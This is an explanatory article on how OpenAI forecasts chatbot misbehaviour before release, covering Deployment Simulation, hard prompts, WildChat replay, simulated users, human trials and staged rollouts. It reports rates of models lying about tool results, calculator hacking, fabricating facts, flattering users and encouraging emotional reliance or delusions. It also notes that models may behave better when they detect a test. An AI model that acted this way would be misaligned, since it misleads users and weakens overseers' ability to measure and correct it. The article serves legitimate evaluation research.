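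Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who didn't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The list had 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about the results of a web search.

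Tests made from real conversations are also harder for models to recognise, which is useful because a model might behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all of the traditional tests.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

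The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 is off by that much, and so is a forecast of 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
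| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusion, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

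OpenAI's system cards also report results on hard prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content, in the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). But three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller difference.

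It was harder to beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the real result. If the forecast rate is $p$, and $K$ of $N$ replies turn out to be bad, the score is

$$L=-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N},$$

and a lower score is better. Deployment Simulation scored better than the simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Large errors about common behaviours have the most effect on this average. A failure with fabricated facts, where the forecast was 127.2 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322.3, slightly outweighed the success with lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

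The simulation came closer than the simple assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them.

OpenAI pre-registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the results, but they did not make all of them before the model's release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulator and filed a new set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The figures above come from the second set. The first set did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin.

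OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur almost 5,000 times daily. The company still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe dangers.

### Errors in the simulator and changes in the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered a sample of its own users' conversations again. Let $F$ be the original forecast, $S$ the rate in this later simulation and $A$ the actual rate. Then

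$$\frac{F}{A}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{A}.$$

The ratio $F/S$ measures the effect of the changed conversations, because it compares old and new conversations using the same model and simulator. The ratio $S/A$ measures the simulator's own error, because it compares simulated and real answers to the same kind of conversation. In an invented example, $F$ is 12 per 100,000, $S$ is 8 and $A$ is 16. Using old conversations raises the estimate by half, and the simulator's error halves it. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is three-quarters of the true rate.

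For GPT-5.4, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect these errors arose mainly because they generated the test answers with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed.

Tools are harder to simulate. A web search may return different pages from one week to the next, and an unreleased model with access to real files could delete them during a test. For its internal coding agents, OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model information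 such as the original files and a record of past tool responses.

OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with that model. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned that its estimates for ChatGPT sometimes had "significant biases".

### Would this work for a new product?

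Changed conversations caused only modest errors, which is reassuring, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, released three months apart. Someone who had never talked to ChatGPT about being lonely had no particular reason to start in March 2026. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

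For a typical category, the rates varied more over the weeks one model was in use than they did between one model and the next. This suggests that a forecast should use the most recent conversations available, though some of the variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

A company that launches its first companion app has no old companion conversations to replay. Suppose it borrows 100,000 conversations from its homework helper, where 0.01% of conversations, or about 10 in the sample, involve a vulnerable person. If the share in the companion app is 5%, a sample of the same size would contain about 5,000. The company could give the 10 conversations extra weight, but they would all come from students who happened to mention a problem while doing their homework.

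OpenAI's experiments with WildChat give some idea of how much the error grows when conversations change a lot. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

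The loss of accuracy was surprisingly small for conversations two or three years old, but it was uneven. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large in the categories most connected with tools and long tasks as in the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, so it was of little use for predicting what would go wrong when people began to ask for it. A developer should expect the same problem if people start to use its chatbot for companionship after years of using it for essays.

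WildChat is still valuable to outside researchers, who can't see a company's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of its conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its rivals' private data. But WildChat is a poor place to look for emotional dependence. In about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote only one or two messages. People who know strangers will read their chats may also leave out the most private things.

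### Dependence and delusion in the forecasts

Williams and colleagues' list includes one category for replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation, and another for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. It has no category for ordinary sycophancy, so a developer that graded only the list's 20 categories could have missed the flattering update of April 2025, unless the separate audit had picked it up.

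The forecasts for dependence and delusion were poor. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a slight fall in both, but both rose, and the rate of replies encouraging emotional reliance reached about 2.5 times its earlier level. The 92% figure excludes both categories. The real rate for emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Changed conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the simulator must have contributed to the error too.

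The result for delusions is less certain because there were few cases. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so a rate of 3.5 per 100,000 is only about seven replies. A few more or fewer would have changed the estimate a lot.

Even a perfect forecast in these categories would describe only the model's replies. Each replay stops after one answer, so it can't show whether the woman with the street lamps believes the answer, sleeps that night or rings her brother. The rates also don't distinguish between 32 people who each get one bad reply and one person who gets 32, and for dependence that difference could matter more than the total.

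The replay also starts with the old model's earlier answers. If GPT-5.2 responded to the woman's theory with calm skepticism for ten messages, GPT-5.4 continues a sensible conversation. It can't build on its own earlier mistakes, which was the strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found in the logs of delusional conversations. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more than one reply did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But a model can invent a fact or misreport a web search in a single reply, so this result may not hold for delusions that develop over hundreds of messages.

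The forecasts may also leave out some users. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. In May 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes hard prompts and simulated conversations about mental health, but no section on forecasts from representative conversations. Someone who opens ChatGPT late at night for company may well use the default model.

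### Simulated users

In a test with a simulated user, one language model plays a person, perhaps someone lonely or in distress, and responds to each reply from the model being tested. The conversation can continue for as long as the tester likes. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) would call this an interactive evaluation, because it follows how the model's behaviour develops and adapts to the user. A test that examines fixed messages and replies separately is static, even if people do the grading.

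Some researchers argue that static tests miss harms that build up gradually and don't account for differences between users. Some behaviour also appears only after several turns of conversation, as research they cite found for models expressing human-like desires.

OpenAI introduced simulated users for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the simulated people are realistic but deliberately difficult. A grader checks every reply, not only the last one. The GPT-5.5 card gives these shares of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules:

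| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 93.7% |

A score of 98.5% can still mean that many long conversations contain a bad reply. If each reply had an independent 1.5% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 53% chance of containing at least one that did. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain bad replies, but those that did would contain more of them. The self-harm score fell by four percentage points, which means that the share of replies breaking the rules nearly tripled, from 2.3% to 6.3%, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the lower score.

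The results for GPT-5.4 show that two tests can agree and still be wrong. Before the release, tests with simulated users indicated that the model had improved on emotional reliance and mental health. An early version of Deployment Simulation also predicted improvement, with the rate for emotional reliance falling from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000 replies. In real use, the rates for both rose.

The tests with simulated users may still have been right. A model can improve with people in obvious distress but get worse with the far larger number who are a little lonely. The real rate would also rise if more users brought up emotional subjects, even if the model handled each one as well as before. But a developer that saw results improve on both tests would naturally have expected fewer bad replies in use.

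Simulations can also test parts of the product outside the model. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry information about a serious risk from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests with several emulated conversations in a row. GPT-5.5 Instant improved at giving safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases where the user might hurt someone else. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels. A 50% improvement could raise the share of safe responses from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The work also focused on acute danger, not on dependence or delusions.

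The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health tests check only whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but testing with simulated users couldn't measure help or harm either. A simulated user can write that it feels worse, but it has no job or relationships that a reply could damage. Ibrahim and colleagues add that simulated people can misrepresent minority groups and make them seem more alike than they are. They still see a use for simulations where an experiment could harm real people, such as research on teenagers or emotional attachment.

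### Trials with people before release

Researchers have to study people to find out how a chatbot affects them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that researchers first set out how a model's behaviour might lead to harm, then measure each step. For flattery, they could measure how often the model agrees with someone, whether that person becomes more certain of being right, and whether they later apologise less often. Once an experiment has confirmed that the behaviour leads to harm, a developer could use an inexpensive test of the model's replies as a warning sign.

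The warning sign could fail if its link to the harm is weak or depends on who the users are. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, for example, empathy would have predicted dependence poorly.

A trial large enough to detect moderate effects would be fairly cheap. In the three-week experiment on sycophancy, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives by 0.20 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size between an old model and a new one, a company would need

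$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.20^2}\approx 392$$

people in each group. If 60% dropped out, roughly as in the ChatGPT trial, it would have to recruit about 980 for each group. Paying $100 to everyone who finished, as that trial did, would cost about $78,000.

Time is a bigger obstacle for a company that releases models quickly. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after about four weeks, so a four-week trial would have taken up the whole interval. Two successive models may also differ less from each other than a neutral chatbot does from one told to flatter people. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

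No trial of this size could reveal much about psychosis. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would mean about half a case among the 784 people who finished. A company running such a trial might also exclude people with a history of psychosis to protect them, and would then learn nothing about the group most at risk.

OpenAI collected feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before its release. Such feedback can reveal that a model is annoying or unreliable at work. It is much less likely to reveal dependence, because detecting that would require asking the same people about their lives before and after weeks of use. Even if the partners had been randomly chosen ChatGPT users, there would have been only a 26% chance that any of them had the heightened attachment that OpenAI estimates in 0.15% of weekly users.

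### Releasing to a few people first

A company can also give the new model to a small random group of users and keep everyone else on the old one. This avoids the simulator's errors, because the people, the product and the conversations are all real. But a staged release helps catch a problem only if the company measures something that would reveal it. OpenAI ran a similar A/B test before the April 2025 update, but users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI got no warning from it.

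Grading the replies would have been a better check on GPT-5.4 than asking users whether they liked them. The rate of replies encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. A randomized trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting that rise with about 92,000 graded replies from each model. With one reply per person, about 0.01% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have received the new model. Detecting the smaller rise in replies that reinforced delusions, from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, would have required about 2.4 million replies from each model, or about 0.3% of users. OpenAI could have collected either sample within days, though grading the larger one would have cost more.

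A slower release also limits the harm done before the company finds a problem. The April 2025 update reached everyone within two days, and OpenAI recognised the problem on the fourth day. If the company had held the update at 1% of its 500 million weekly users until then, about 5 million people would have had it. But some of the warning came from users' reactions, so a smaller release might have taken longer to reveal the problem.

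Volunteers are a useful alternative because they can agree in advance to answer questions about their sleep, friendships and mood. But people who sign up to try an unfinished model are probably more enthusiastic about technology than most users, and may be better at spotting the model's mistakes. A company can't assume their results apply to everyone, but it can at least compare the new model fairly with the old one by giving the new one to a random half of the volunteers.

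A few days of staged release still can't reveal a habit that takes months to form. The company could keep a random group of users on the old model for six months and compare their well-being with that of users on the new one. The results could guide the next release, but they would come too late for this one because almost everyone else would already have been using the new model for six months.

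A company cannot use any of these methods to find out how many people will eventually use its model. The table shows what each method can reveal about the other three quantities that determine expected harm: the share of users in each context ($s_c$), the rate of bad behaviour there ($r_c$) and the chance that it hurts someone ($h_c$).

| Method | Contexts of use ($s_c$) | Bad behaviour ($r_c$) | Resulting harm ($h_c$) |
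|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | No | In cases the tester selects | No |
| Deployment Simulation | As they were with the old model | In one reply | No |
| WildChat replay | As they were in 2023–24, among volunteers | In one reply | No |
| Simulated users | No | Over many replies | No |
| Trial with people | Among participants | Over weeks | Common harms that appear within weeks |
| Opt-in preview | Among volunteers | In real use | Only if the company follows people up |
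| Random staged release | Among ordinary users, early on | In real use | Only if the company follows people up |
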